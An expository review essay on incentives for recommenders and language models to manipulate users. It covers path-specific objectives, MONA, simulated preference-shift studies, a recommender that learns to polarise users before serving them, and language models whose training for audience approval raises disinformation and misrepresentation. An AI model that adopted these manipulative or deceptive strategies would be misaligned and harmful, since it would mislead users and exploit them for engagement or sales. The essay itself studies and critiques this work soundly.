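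The distinction matters because the existing remedies depend on assumptions about the true reward parameters. In a standard reward-tampering problem, there is a correct set of reward parameters that the system cannot change. The system has only an estimate of them, which it may distort in its own favour. Three of the remedies that Kasirzadeh and Evans examine remove the incentive to do this, but they require "uninformativity", meaning that the true parameters have no effect on the next state.

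A recommender cannot meet this requirement. Users' opinions affect what they click on, and the system's state has to include recent clicks for it to plan for later rewards. There is also no correct value that the system cannot influence, because its recommendations can change the opinions themselves.

Carey and colleagues suggest a fourth remedy, which does not need this assumption. It rewards the system for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people also change for reasons of their own. Someone who independently becomes interested in politics would still get few political articles, because the model would be out of date. Updating the model from her clicks would solve this, but her clicks may also reflect the system's influence, and nobody yet has a reliable way to separate that influence from her own changes of interest.

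Carroll and colleagues instead describe the same situation as one in which the user's judgement is a reward function that the system can change. The difference matters little in practice, because on either description a long-horizon system can gain by changing the user, and the evidence of what she thinks comes from behaviour that the system may already have influenced.

### Putting beliefs in the objective

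The most direct repair is to reward the system for good beliefs or penalise it for bad ones. Someone then has to decide which beliefs are good. Farquhar and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, use the term "delicate state" for a part of the world that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. They give five reasons why a reward may be hard to specify:

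- People may have no agreed ranking of the possibilities, or it may be unethical to write one down. Political views are an example.
- A ranking may exist, but the designers may be unable to describe it reliably.
- The system may be able to disable the penalty.
- The law may forbid the reward, as it might if the system profited from moving a market price.
- Society may want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

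Factual beliefs are an easier case than political views, because most people would agree that a customer's opinion of her water should match the test results. But the shop would have to know the water quality at each address, find out what each customer believes, and decide how many sales an accurate belief is worth.

Over ten visits, the article leads to 0.271 filter sales per customer and the listing to 0.20, but the article needlessly worries 30% of its readers. The listing scores higher only if the penalty for each needlessly worried customer exceeds about 0.24 of a filter sale. Adding a coupon to the article raises its sales to 0.291 per customer and the required penalty to about 0.30. The required penalty also grows if customers stay worried for more visits.

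The shop could reward something easier to measure than belief. For example, it could give the system a small reward whenever a customer opens the page of test results, since reading them usually leads to accurate beliefs. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses objectives that reward a step towards a goal as well as the goal itself. In its main example, reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the system then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the intermediate step brings even a small reward, the system can get more reward on average by staying there than by going on to the goal. The shop's recommender might likewise learn to keep customers checking the test results, which anxious customers will do more often than reassured ones.

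A belief term in the objective also rewards the system for controlling what people believe, and the company chooses which way to push those beliefs. This may be acceptable for beliefs about water quality, where anyone can check the tests, but it would be much harder to justify on a news site.

### Optimising for preferences that the system can change

Another proposal is to train systems to satisfy users' preferences rather than to maximise sales. Carroll and colleagues examine what this means when the system can change those preferences. They add a "cognitive state" to the usual model of reinforcement learning, which covers anything that affects how a person judges the system's actions, including beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's choices can move a person from one state to another.

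In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob does not want to see them, so the first exposure scores −100 by his standards. But it turns him into a believer, and each later exposure scores +100 by his new standards. Over three exposures the total is +100, so a system that maximises the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will convert him. No policy is best by both standards, because the original Bob would want the system never to show him such material and the converted Bob would want it always to do so.

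They prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states, where the change from the first to the second is irreversible. A system with a long enough horizon will cause the change if the average reward available afterwards is higher than the best average available without it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an aligned system should maximise, which differ in whose judgement counts.

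| Notion | Whose judgement counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Favours turning users into people who are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The user's at the end, applied to everything that happened | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Can lock in early views or make the later user miserable |
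| Natural shifts reward | The user's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on improving on that development, and can still favour harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, with no change allowed to how it develops | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user's at the present step only | Can favour clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
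| Privileged reward | A single judgement that designers treat as correct | Requires someone to choose it, and can lead users away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every judgement the user could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning are closest to the real-time version, with clicks as a proxy for satisfaction. Using the final judgement is worse in Bob's case, because a single exposure is enough to make him approve of it.

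A system that relies on the user's initial judgement can still favour changing what the user wants, although this approach looks safer because the system gains nothing from any later change. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition will push him into a poet's life, where he comes to hate being a poet, and will then keep him there because his original self would have approved.

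ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It accepts a policy only if the user would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing, under every judgement they could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one for which any alternative that is better under one judgement is worse under another. In the shop example, ParetoUD would exclude the alarming article if customers who trust their water would object to it, but it could exclude a true warning for the same reason.

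These results cover more kinds of influence than the path criterion does. Carroll and colleagues say that a notion creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the user develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. A shop that counts only today's sales and shows the article because of its coupon has such an incentive, although the worry the article causes is a by-product. A notion can therefore fail in the table even when the system changes people only as a side effect of pursuing its objective.

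Later papers extend the approach but don't settle which of these notions to use. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a population rather than a single user, and criticises personal assistants that treat the preferences they currently infer as a fixed target. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose governing how preferences develop, so that changes rest on good evidence and people endorse them on reflection. This reasonably describes acceptable influence, but somebody must still decide which changes meet the description.

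### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues try to avoid ranking beliefs at all. Their path-specific objective gives a system credit for the effects of its choice on reward, except those that pass through the delicate state. In words, the score of a choice is:

*the expected total reward if the choice had its usual effect on everything else, but the delicate state developed as it would have under a default choice*

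In the shop, the delicate state is the customer's belief about her water, and the default choice is the product listing. To score the plain article, we count its immediate sales, then assume that customers buy on later visits as if the article had convinced nobody. This calculation, also used in the test for a control incentive, gives 0.19. The listing scores 0.20, so the system drops the article.

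The version with the coupon scores 0.21 by the same calculation, so the system still shows it. It still worries 30% of its readers, although the worry is no longer a reason for the choice. This is why Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content also happens to be radicalising.

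A rule against changing customers' beliefs would exclude both versions of the article, along with any page that taught customers something true. The path-specific objective is more flexible. If customers become worried after a newspaper reports a chemical leak, the system can show them filters, because the system did not cause the worry.

To use the objective, designers must estimate what customers would have believed under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, forecasting how beliefs usually change, or assuming they stay as they were at the start. All three require some information about beliefs, which are hard to observe. The shop never sees a customer who read the article but kept the beliefs she would have had without it. Experiments alone cannot generally supply this information beyond a single step, so designers have to rely on simulation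 or further assumptions.

The method can also be expensive. Dropping the plain article reduces sales per customer over ten visits from 0.271 to 0.20, about a quarter. Because the company loses most where influence was most profitable, it has the least reason to adopt the method in the cases where it would help most.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does not require estimates of what people believe. At each step, the system maximises its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. The overseer must judge this without seeing the action's results. The paper proves that the system then has no control incentive on later states, because later rewards do not enter its objective.

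In the shop, a reviewer who never saw the later sales figures would rate each page, and the system's reward would be that rating plus today's sales. The system would not be rewarded for worrying customers to increase future purchases unless the reviewer approved of it. The coupon version would still score highest because of today's sales unless the reviewer marked it down, and the system would also be rewarded for pages that the reviewer approved of by mistake. According to the paper, the method does not solve single-step problems, such as a chatbot that agrees with whatever a user already believes. The paper advises against using the method on the systems of its day because it could stop them from learning good strategies that the overseer does not understand.

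### Asking users what they value on reflection

The remaining proposal is to reward recommenders for what people say they value after time to think. Clicks are a poor guide to this. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants from practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and general values, and these can conflict. Someone may click on every alarming story about food and water while wishing she read fewer of them, and she can say so if asked to reflect. People can also say what kinds of influence they accept. A customer might be happy for the shop to inform her but not to frighten her into buying something. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models should allow such judgements about changes in one's own preferences, which their current model can express only indirectly.

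The timing of the question is a problem. If the shop asks a customer after she has read the article, she may say it was the most useful thing on the site, because she now thinks it protected her from unsafe water. The system would then earn a reward for convincing her. If the shop asks beforehand and never asks again, it holds her to views she might have had good reason to revise.

The way a question is asked can also change the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments by Kahneman and Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment when they read about survival rates rather than death rates, although the probabilities were the same. People's stated preferences also depend on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A system that could influence how the shop words its questions would have another way to raise its score.

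One response is to optimise for what a person would value if she were fully informed and unbiased. Carroll and colleagues class this as a privileged reward. This approach requires designers to decide what counts as ideal reflection. The person may also never reach that state, in which case nobody can ask her what she would value in it.

Factual beliefs add a problem that more careful thought will not solve. A customer can reflect on whether she wants to be frightened for profit, but she cannot learn what is in her water that way. She needs the test results to judge the article fairly, and a shop that trains its AI system only on sales has little reason to show them to her.

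## Simulated recommenders and simulated users

A recommender may have an incentive to change its users but never learn to do so. Researchers can test whether it learns by using simulations, where they can measure users' interests directly and train the same recommender many times. Three early studies, from 2020, 2022 and 2023, used such simulations. Their recommenders chose among ten options or fewer, and the researchers wrote the rules by which users changed. The experiments tested whether the recommenders would learn those rules during training and use them.

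### Selection can bring back a long horizon

Krueger and colleagues began with two "unit tests", problems so simple that a program capable of responding to a hidden incentive would almost certainly do so. In the first, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error in the current round but removes all uncertainty about the first number in the next. A program that learns to do this fails the test, because it has made the task easier instead of predicting well.

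The second test is closer to the case of the shop's alarming article, which reduces sales today but adds more sales later than it lost. In each round the learner either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and its choice in the previous round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers a learner's reward by 0.5 in the present round and raises it by 1 in the next. A short-horizon learner should therefore always defect, and it passes the test if it does. A long-horizon learner should cooperate, because constant cooperation earns 0 a round and constant defection earns −0.5.

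With ordinary training, short-horizon learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and ranks them after a fixed number of steps. It replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then randomly adjusts settings such as how fast each one learns. Each learner still optimised only for the present round, but in large populations with frequent rankings they often failed. A large population is more likely to include a learner that happens to cooperate and does well, and frequent rankings give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

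Some populations failed even when the outer loop ranked their learners after every round, so the outer loop's longer time horizon can't explain every failure. Krueger and colleagues give an example of five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 0.5, and the outer loop copies it over a second learner. In the next round, the copy earns 0.5 because the learner it replaced had cooperated, while the original earns −0.5 because it had defected. The outer loop then replaces the original with the copy, so defection does not spread.

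A similar confusion can arise without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues trained a Q-learning program that put no weight on future rewards. In ten of 30 runs, it failed by continuing to cooperate. It cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of the five runs they show in detail. The program rated each choice by the average reward that had followed it, and because it usually repeated its last choice, it credited cooperation with rewards that earlier cooperation had earned. A shop that kept showing alarming articles to the same customers could make the same mistake, crediting today's article with filter sales that last month's article had caused.

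The Q-learning result, though, appeared only when the researchers started the program from a cooperative state and gave it an invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Otherwise, the program always learned to defect. The result shows that setting the weight on the future to zero does not guarantee short-horizon behaviour, but it gives little reason to expect failure in ordinary use.

In these tests, context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, and every Q-learning run passed. The main exception was a population of ten learners ranked after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

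### The simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user visits, the recommender puts an article at the top of the page, and the user chooses what to click based on their interests. The user then becomes more interested in whatever type of article they were shown. They also become more likely to return, by an amount that depends on how much the article interested them. The simulation can therefore separate a change in users' interests from a change in who visits.

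Each of 20 recommenders learned to predict which article its simulated user would choose. In 20 trials, the researchers compared ordinary training with training that also replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate every ten steps. With copying, accuracy rose faster, users' interests and each site's audience changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, nearly all visits to a site typically came from a single type of user.

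A more accurate recommender shows users their favourite topics more often, which in this simulation is enough to strengthen those interests. Greater accuracy could therefore cause more drift by itself, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same accuracy. The outer loop produced less drift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it. They infer that only fairly strong recommenders can take advantage of the incentive. However, timing may explain part of the pattern, because drift builds up with every recommendation, and the outer loop reaches low accuracies after fewer steps and then has longer to run at high ones.

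The results also depended on the settings, holding when all types of user started out about equally common and the audience could shift faster than interests did. Krueger and colleagues suspect that sudden changes of interest would force the recommender to relearn its task, leaving little for the outer loop to improve.

Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift that came with the outer loop here, and it slowed learning when there was no outer loop. The 20 sites started with identical users, but the users' interests diverged across sites, so swapping kept moving recommenders that had adapted to one audience to another with different interests.

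Farquhar and colleagues reran this simulation 100 times for their 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, changing only the score that the outer loop used to choose between recommenders. The new score gave no credit for accuracy that came from changing users' interests. They tested it with three ways of estimating how users would otherwise have developed. All three slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, though the version that used random recommendations as its default policy slowed it slightly more. Accuracy stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. The drift in the audience did not change. This was intended, because Farquhar and colleagues consider it acceptable to build loyalty through good service.

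Interests still drifted under all three scores, and even a random recommender caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive does not guarantee safety when ordinary good predictions also change people. In the terms used earlier, the new score removed the drift that the outer loop had produced as a means, but not the drift that was a by-product.

The rerun also showed that context swapping appeared to reduce drift at first only because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and drift ended up higher.

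### Preference shifts over a long horizon

Krueger and colleagues studied systems that were supposed to have a short horizon. A 2022 paper on preference shifts by Carroll and colleagues compared short-horizon and long-horizon training. Each simulated user in that paper makes ten choices. Each user's preference is an angle on a circle, starting near 130 degrees, and users engage more with items that point the same way.

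In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users' preferences change according to an economic model by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people move towards preferences they expect to be easy to satisfy. If the recommender keeps offering one kind of item, users come to expect more of it and gradually learn to like it. Carroll and colleagues also made users choose less randomly when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees. A recommender can get more engagement from users who choose less randomly, so it gains by moving preferences towards those two values. The simulation therefore builds in Russell's assumption that predictable users are more profitable.

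To judge whether a shift was unwanted, the researchers compared it with a "natural shift", the way preferences would develop if the recommender showed items at random. They scored each recommender by the engagement it obtained, by how much users would have engaged with the same items if they had kept their original preferences, and by how much they would have engaged after a natural shift. They trained two recommenders on engagement alone and two on all three scores with equal weight, which penalised the second pair for moving users' preferences away from where they would otherwise have been.

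| Recommender | Actual engagement | By original preferences | By natural shift | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender obtained 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, but its total was 35% lower. Judged by their original preferences, its users would have got nothing from what it showed them. The short-horizon recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly, and its total was 40% lower than that of the long-horizon recommender with the penalty.

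The penalised recommender's total is high partly because the researchers trained it to maximise that total. The loss of engagement is a more useful finding. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. A company that judged the recommenders on engagement alone would choose the one that changed its users' preferences most.

These scores require knowledge of what users want, which a real company does not have. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to infer preferences from 7,500 records of what users had seen and chosen. They assumed a particular link between preferences and choices, and the model learned from the records how preferences change. It predicted preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules, even when the assumed link was somewhat wrong. It also estimated the natural shift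 well, although its training data included no records of users with a purely random recommender.

Using the model to check a new recommender before launch worked less well. For a long-horizon recommender trained entirely on the model's simulated users, the true total was 3.36, but the model's estimate was 7.17. For the penalised version, the true total was 15.52 and the estimate was 15.15. The model therefore ranked the two correctly but made the worse one look much less harmful than it was. The experiment also shows that a recommender can learn to shift preferences before it has any real users, if it trains on a learned model of how users change.

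Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up that would reward manipulation. Their simulated users hold beliefs only about what they are likely to be shown next. Real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, such as whether tap water is safe, and the researchers expect that a model would need much more varied data to capture these.

### A recommender that hardens its users

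Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a recommender could learn a strategy that works by first showing users something they dislike. Their recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and gets one point per click. Its only inputs are how many items from each source it has shown and how many the user has clicked on. The five training users differ in how likely they are to click.

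| User | Left-wing item | Centrist item | Right-wing item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, whenever a left-wing or right-wing user sees an item from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on items from their own side rises by 1% to 10%. This rule draws on research by Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped the chance at 75% because they thought it unrealistic for anyone to click on everything.

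The trained recommender's strategy had three stages. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed the user different sources to find out which side they were on. For the next quarter, it showed mostly opposing items, although few users clicked on them. It spent the second half showing items from the user's own side, which now drew more clicks. It used the same strategy for right-wing users, with the sides reversed, and for four new kinds of user that were not in its training.

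The recommender skipped the polarising middle stage for centrist users, to whom the hardening rule does not apply. This is good evidence that it includes the stage for other users because of how the stage affects them.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared their recommender with a simple baseline, which recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. They describe the two as getting similar rewards. The simulation's figures help to explain why. If a user were identified from the start as strongly left-wing, showing 30 left-wing items would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Showing 11 right-wing items first would raise the chance of a click on a left-wing item to about 0.72, if each right-wing item raised that chance by the average of 5.5%. The total would be 11 × 0.1 + 19 × 0.72 = 14.8 clicks, a gain of 23%.

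The trained recommender is not told who the user is, and it loses some clicks while testing items to find out. If it uses seven recommendations to test left-wing and centrist items in equal numbers, eight to show right-wing items and fifteen to show left-wing items, it gets about 11.8 clicks. That is only 0.8 more than if it had skipped the right-wing items. The baseline gets about 11.7 if it always identifies the correct source, but its random stage includes about three right-wing items, which harden the user a little by accident. Both recommenders therefore benefit from hardening, so their similar rewards do not show that it is worthless.

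Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that repeated training runs produced the polarising strategy when a simpler one did nearly as well. The small difference is also mildly encouraging, since a company that noticed its recommender doing this could give up the strategy with little loss in performance.

Users in this simulation never leave, however many items they dislike. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* adds the risk that users leave, and gives each user a score for political belief. One of its systems was explicitly rewarded for pushing users' beliefs to the extremes. It first showed people content that raised their engagement and then moved them towards one extreme or the other. Close to half of the centrists left, and the system's best click rate among centrists was lower than the comparison system's. A recommender rewarded only for clicks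 would gain less from polarising people if it lost this many of them. The systems without the reward for extreme beliefs also drew users into narrow ranges of belief, though not only at the two extremes.

### Influence built in by assumption

The main criticism of all this work is that the researchers assumed what critics of recommenders most need to prove. They wrote one rule that makes simulated users change and another that makes the change raise clicks. The researchers largely accept this criticism. Krueger and colleagues state that the shifts on their news site happen "by construction" and call the site an extremely crude representation of reality. Kasirzadeh and Evans say they were not trying to simulate polarisation accurately.

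The researchers reply that the experiments test the effects of training. They did not program the outer loop to favour recommenders that changed their users, and learners without an outer loop passed the unit tests in the same environment. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender learned its three stages from click counts rather than having them programmed in. Several results were also unwelcome or unexpected, such as the failure of context swapping on the news site. The simulations therefore support the claim that if recommendations change people and the change increases the recommender's reward, some common training methods can produce recommenders that exploit this.

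This is a good reply, but how far it applies to real platforms depends on the size of the effects. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, showing a strongly left-wing user one right-wing item at the start loses the recommender 0.3 clicks. The recommender comes out ahead only if this raises the chance of a click on each of the next 29 left-wing items by more than about 2.6%. The simulated effect averages 5.5%, but if it were half the threshold, the best strategy would be to leave the user's opinions alone. A session of 300 recommendations would lower the threshold to about 0.3%, provided the effect lasted. Real users may see thousands of items, but they also forget, and they hear about politics from many other sources.

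The simulations also give recommenders few options. With only three sources to choose from, a recommender soon runs out of ways to please users without changing them. Real platforms can search enormous collections for something that suits a user better, which supports Freitas-Groff's objection. Researchers can also train a simulated recommender on as many users as they choose to generate, which makes a small gain much easier to find than it would be in a company's records.

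A further gap is that the three main studies model what users are likely to click on or enjoy, not what they believe. Krueger and colleagues base their rule on research on belief by Pennycook and colleagues, but the rule only makes users click more.

### Language models as users

More recent simulations replace some of these rules with language models that act as users. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon? (2026)*, a study of whether recommenders narrow what people see, gives each simulated user a written profile, a memory of recent choices and a full history of its actions. The language model periodically reviews the history and updates the profile, so tastes can change in response to recommendations without a formula that fixes the direction or size of the change.

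This partly answers the criticism, because researchers no longer decide in advance that opposing articles harden people by 5.5%. But the results now depend on the language model's own tendencies. If a simulated customer becomes afraid of tap water after reading one article, that may reflect how people react or only how the model tends to continue such a story. Researchers have to compare simulated users with real ones to find out.

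Some studies have compared simulated users with real ones, mainly because companies want a cheap way to test recommenders before launch. *SimUSER (2025)* used language-model users to choose a recommender's settings, then tried those settings on a real service. The settings raised engagement and satisfaction, while settings chosen by a standard measure of ranking quality did no better than the existing system. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing (2026)* compared simulated responses with the results of real experiments on food recommendations. It reports that simulated users behave more like people when they are given a daily life, with a time and place for each choice.

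These results concern how people respond to a recommender, and a simulated user can reproduce those responses without changing as a person would. A study of influence would most need to get those changes right, but simulated users are weakest over long periods. *AlignUSER* (2026) reports that they struggle to reproduce human behaviour that depends on long-term consequences, such as deciding when to add something to a basket or leave the site. *PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that current agents give realistic short-term responses but miss tiredness, mood and shifting preferences. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* acknowledges that its simulated lives may not include abrupt shifts in preference.

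*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents? (2026)*, a case study of the social network Moltbook, raises the more basic question of whether language-model agents have lasting patterns of engagement comparable to human preferences. These agents usually keep nothing from one session to the next. A simulation can give them a memory, as the study of information cocoons does, but its designer then decides what they remember and how often they update their tastes.

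Zhang and colleagues try to fill the gap with a simulator that tracks three changing internal states for each user and adjusts them to fit records of real behaviour. Carroll and colleagues took a similar approach in 2022. The difficulty in both cases is that the records cover only what people did, and the researchers infer the internal states to explain it.

More realistic simulated users could also make the original problem worse, because a recommender can learn to change users' tastes only if it trains on users whose tastes can change. Choosing settings in *SimUSER* is a form of outer selection, since it keeps whichever settings simulated users respond to best. *CORAL (2026)* moves such a loop onto a live service, where an AI agent repeatedly adjusts the recommender, measures the effects and uses them to decide what to change next. The loop is meant to improve the recommender, but like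 any outer loop it could also select for influence over users.

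## Language models trained to sell, campaign and please users

A recommender can only show items that already exist, so the shop's recommender can put an alarming article about tap water on the page but cannot make the article more alarming. A language model writes the message itself. If the shop uses one to write its product listings, the model could produce accurate listings, exaggerated ones or ones that report a chemical leak that never happened, and training can favour any of these.

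This also means a belief can lead to a sale sooner. In the earlier example, causing worry about tap water took three visits to pay off, so only a long-horizon system gained by doing it. A language model can tell a customer that a filter removes lead, convince them and make the sale in one visit, so even a short-horizon system has an incentive to cause the belief.

A false claim does not by itself show that such an incentive caused it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a model that tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have learned to agree with whatever users seem to believe, because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's belief would help it achieve. In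 the third case alone, the model makes the claim because of what the user will believe.

Shi and colleagues also distinguish invented claims from omissions and from true statements that mislead. They surveyed 50 tests of deception in language models. All of them check for invented claims, but only nine check for omissions and three touch on misleading truths. A study that counts only false statements can therefore miss other ways of misleading a customer.

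### Simulated customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. Both are small by current standards, with about eight billion parameters each. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic products, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source.

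For each item, the model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, then chose the product they would buy, the candidate they would vote for or the post they would like. GPT-4o-mini worked from short biographies, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate the version that most of the audience chose. The second, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments on both versions. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

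The researchers then compared each trained model with its untrained version. Llama's sales pitches won 56.3% of choices after rejection fine-tuning and 55.9% after text feedback. Qwen's sales pitches barely improved, winning 50.1% and 50.5% respectively, but its social media posts won 57.5% after text feedback. The study's abstract describes Llama's 56.3% result as a 6.3% increase in sales. However, every simulated customer had to buy one of two products, so the result doesn't show whether better pitches would lead more people to buy.

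A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for problems. The table gives the percentage of texts that it flagged.

| Problem | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
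| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Most of the rates rose, but many of the rises are small in absolute terms. With text feedback, misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a relative increase of 14% but only about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and the whole rise comes from the first check, where its percentages correspond to 18 flagged pitches before training and 28 afterwards. In each of the other two checks, they correspond to 26 both before and after.

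The social media result for Qwen is much better supported. With text feedback, the number of posts containing disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 to about 49, and the three checks agreed closely. But the same training for engagement reduced Llama's disinformation from 7.78% to 5.53%, while its posts became more popular with the audience.

A text counted as disinformation if it contained a number that was not in the source, such as a post that raised a bombing's death toll from "at least 78" to 80. This measure would include a correct figure from another source but miss a false statement without a number. In sales, GPT-4o checked for conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive. El and Zou give the example of a pitch that described a smartwatch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. The comparison was with the description, not the product,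 so the case may really have been silicone.

The researchers also compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones, using 20 texts for each kind of problem. The labels for sales misrepresentation matched in 18 of the 20 cases, including all ten unproblematic pitches. But ten pitches are too few to show that GPT-4o is accurate enough to measure such low rates of misrepresentation. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of acceptable pitches would still label all ten correctly about 80% of the time, and those errors alone would produce a rate close to the ones measured for Llama.

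### How the abstract pairs gains with harms

The abstract reports a gain and one or more harms for each task, as though the same model and training method had produced both. The study's tables show that they did so only for social media. In sales, the gain comes from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning and the harm from Llama trained with text feedback. In elections, the gain comes from Llama trained with text feedback and both harms come from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning.

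| Task | Gain in the abstract | Relative rise in harm in the abstract | Rise for the model and method that produced the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Misrepresentation 14.0% | Misrepresentation 5.7% |
| Elections | 4.9% | Disinformation 22.3%, populism 12.5% | Disinformation 26.2%, populism 8.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% | Disinformation 188.6%, unsafe encouragement 16.3% | The same |

The mismatch matters most in sales, where the matched rise is less than half the published rise. In elections, one harm is larger than in the abstract and the other is smaller.

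The findings also depend on the audience. The researchers repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. This audience also chose the trained models more often, but the rate of problems rose in 13 of 20 comparisons, compared with 18 of 20 for the first audience. Misrepresentation and populist language still rose in every case. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Llama's largest rise in sales misrepresentation, from 2.44% to 3.58%, occurred with this second audience and text feedback.

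### Whether the false claims won the choices

If a model learns to mislead because misleading works, its false claims should help it win choices. The study did not compare the win rates of false and accurate pitches, but its figures limit how much the false ones could have raised the overall win rate. After text feedback, GPT-4o flagged 2.60% of Llama's sales pitches as misleading. Even if those pitches had won all of their choices instead of half, they would have added only 1.3 percentage points to the overall win rate. The actual gain was 5.9 points, so most of it must have come from pitches that GPT-4o did not flag.

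The same calculation for Qwen's social media posts accounts for at most 2.4 points of a 7.5-point gain. Unflagged exaggeration or better writing could explain some of the rest. In Qwen's sales pitches, misrepresentation rose by 57% after rejection fine-tuning, but the win rate rose by less than 0.1 percentage points.

A persuasive style could produce false claims as a by-product. A pitch that mentions a product's material, weight and battery life gives the model more chances to make a mistake than a vague one does. If audiences like detail, training will favour detailed pitches, and errors will increase even if the errors themselves don't help sell the product. Fine-tuning might also make a model less accurate regardless of which pitches it is trained on. A comparison model trained on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the increase in errors comes from fine-tuning alone.

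El and Zou tested the trained Llama model's pitches on real people. They showed 38 participants pairs of descriptions for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result of 55.9%. The study's *p*-value of about 0.00016 overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats all 925 answers as independent, although each person answered about 25 questions and everyone in a group saw the same pairs.

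The human test shows that the audience simulation was a reasonable guide to which pitches people prefer. The study otherwise measured what the models said. Nobody bought anything, and the researchers did not ask participants what they believed about the products.

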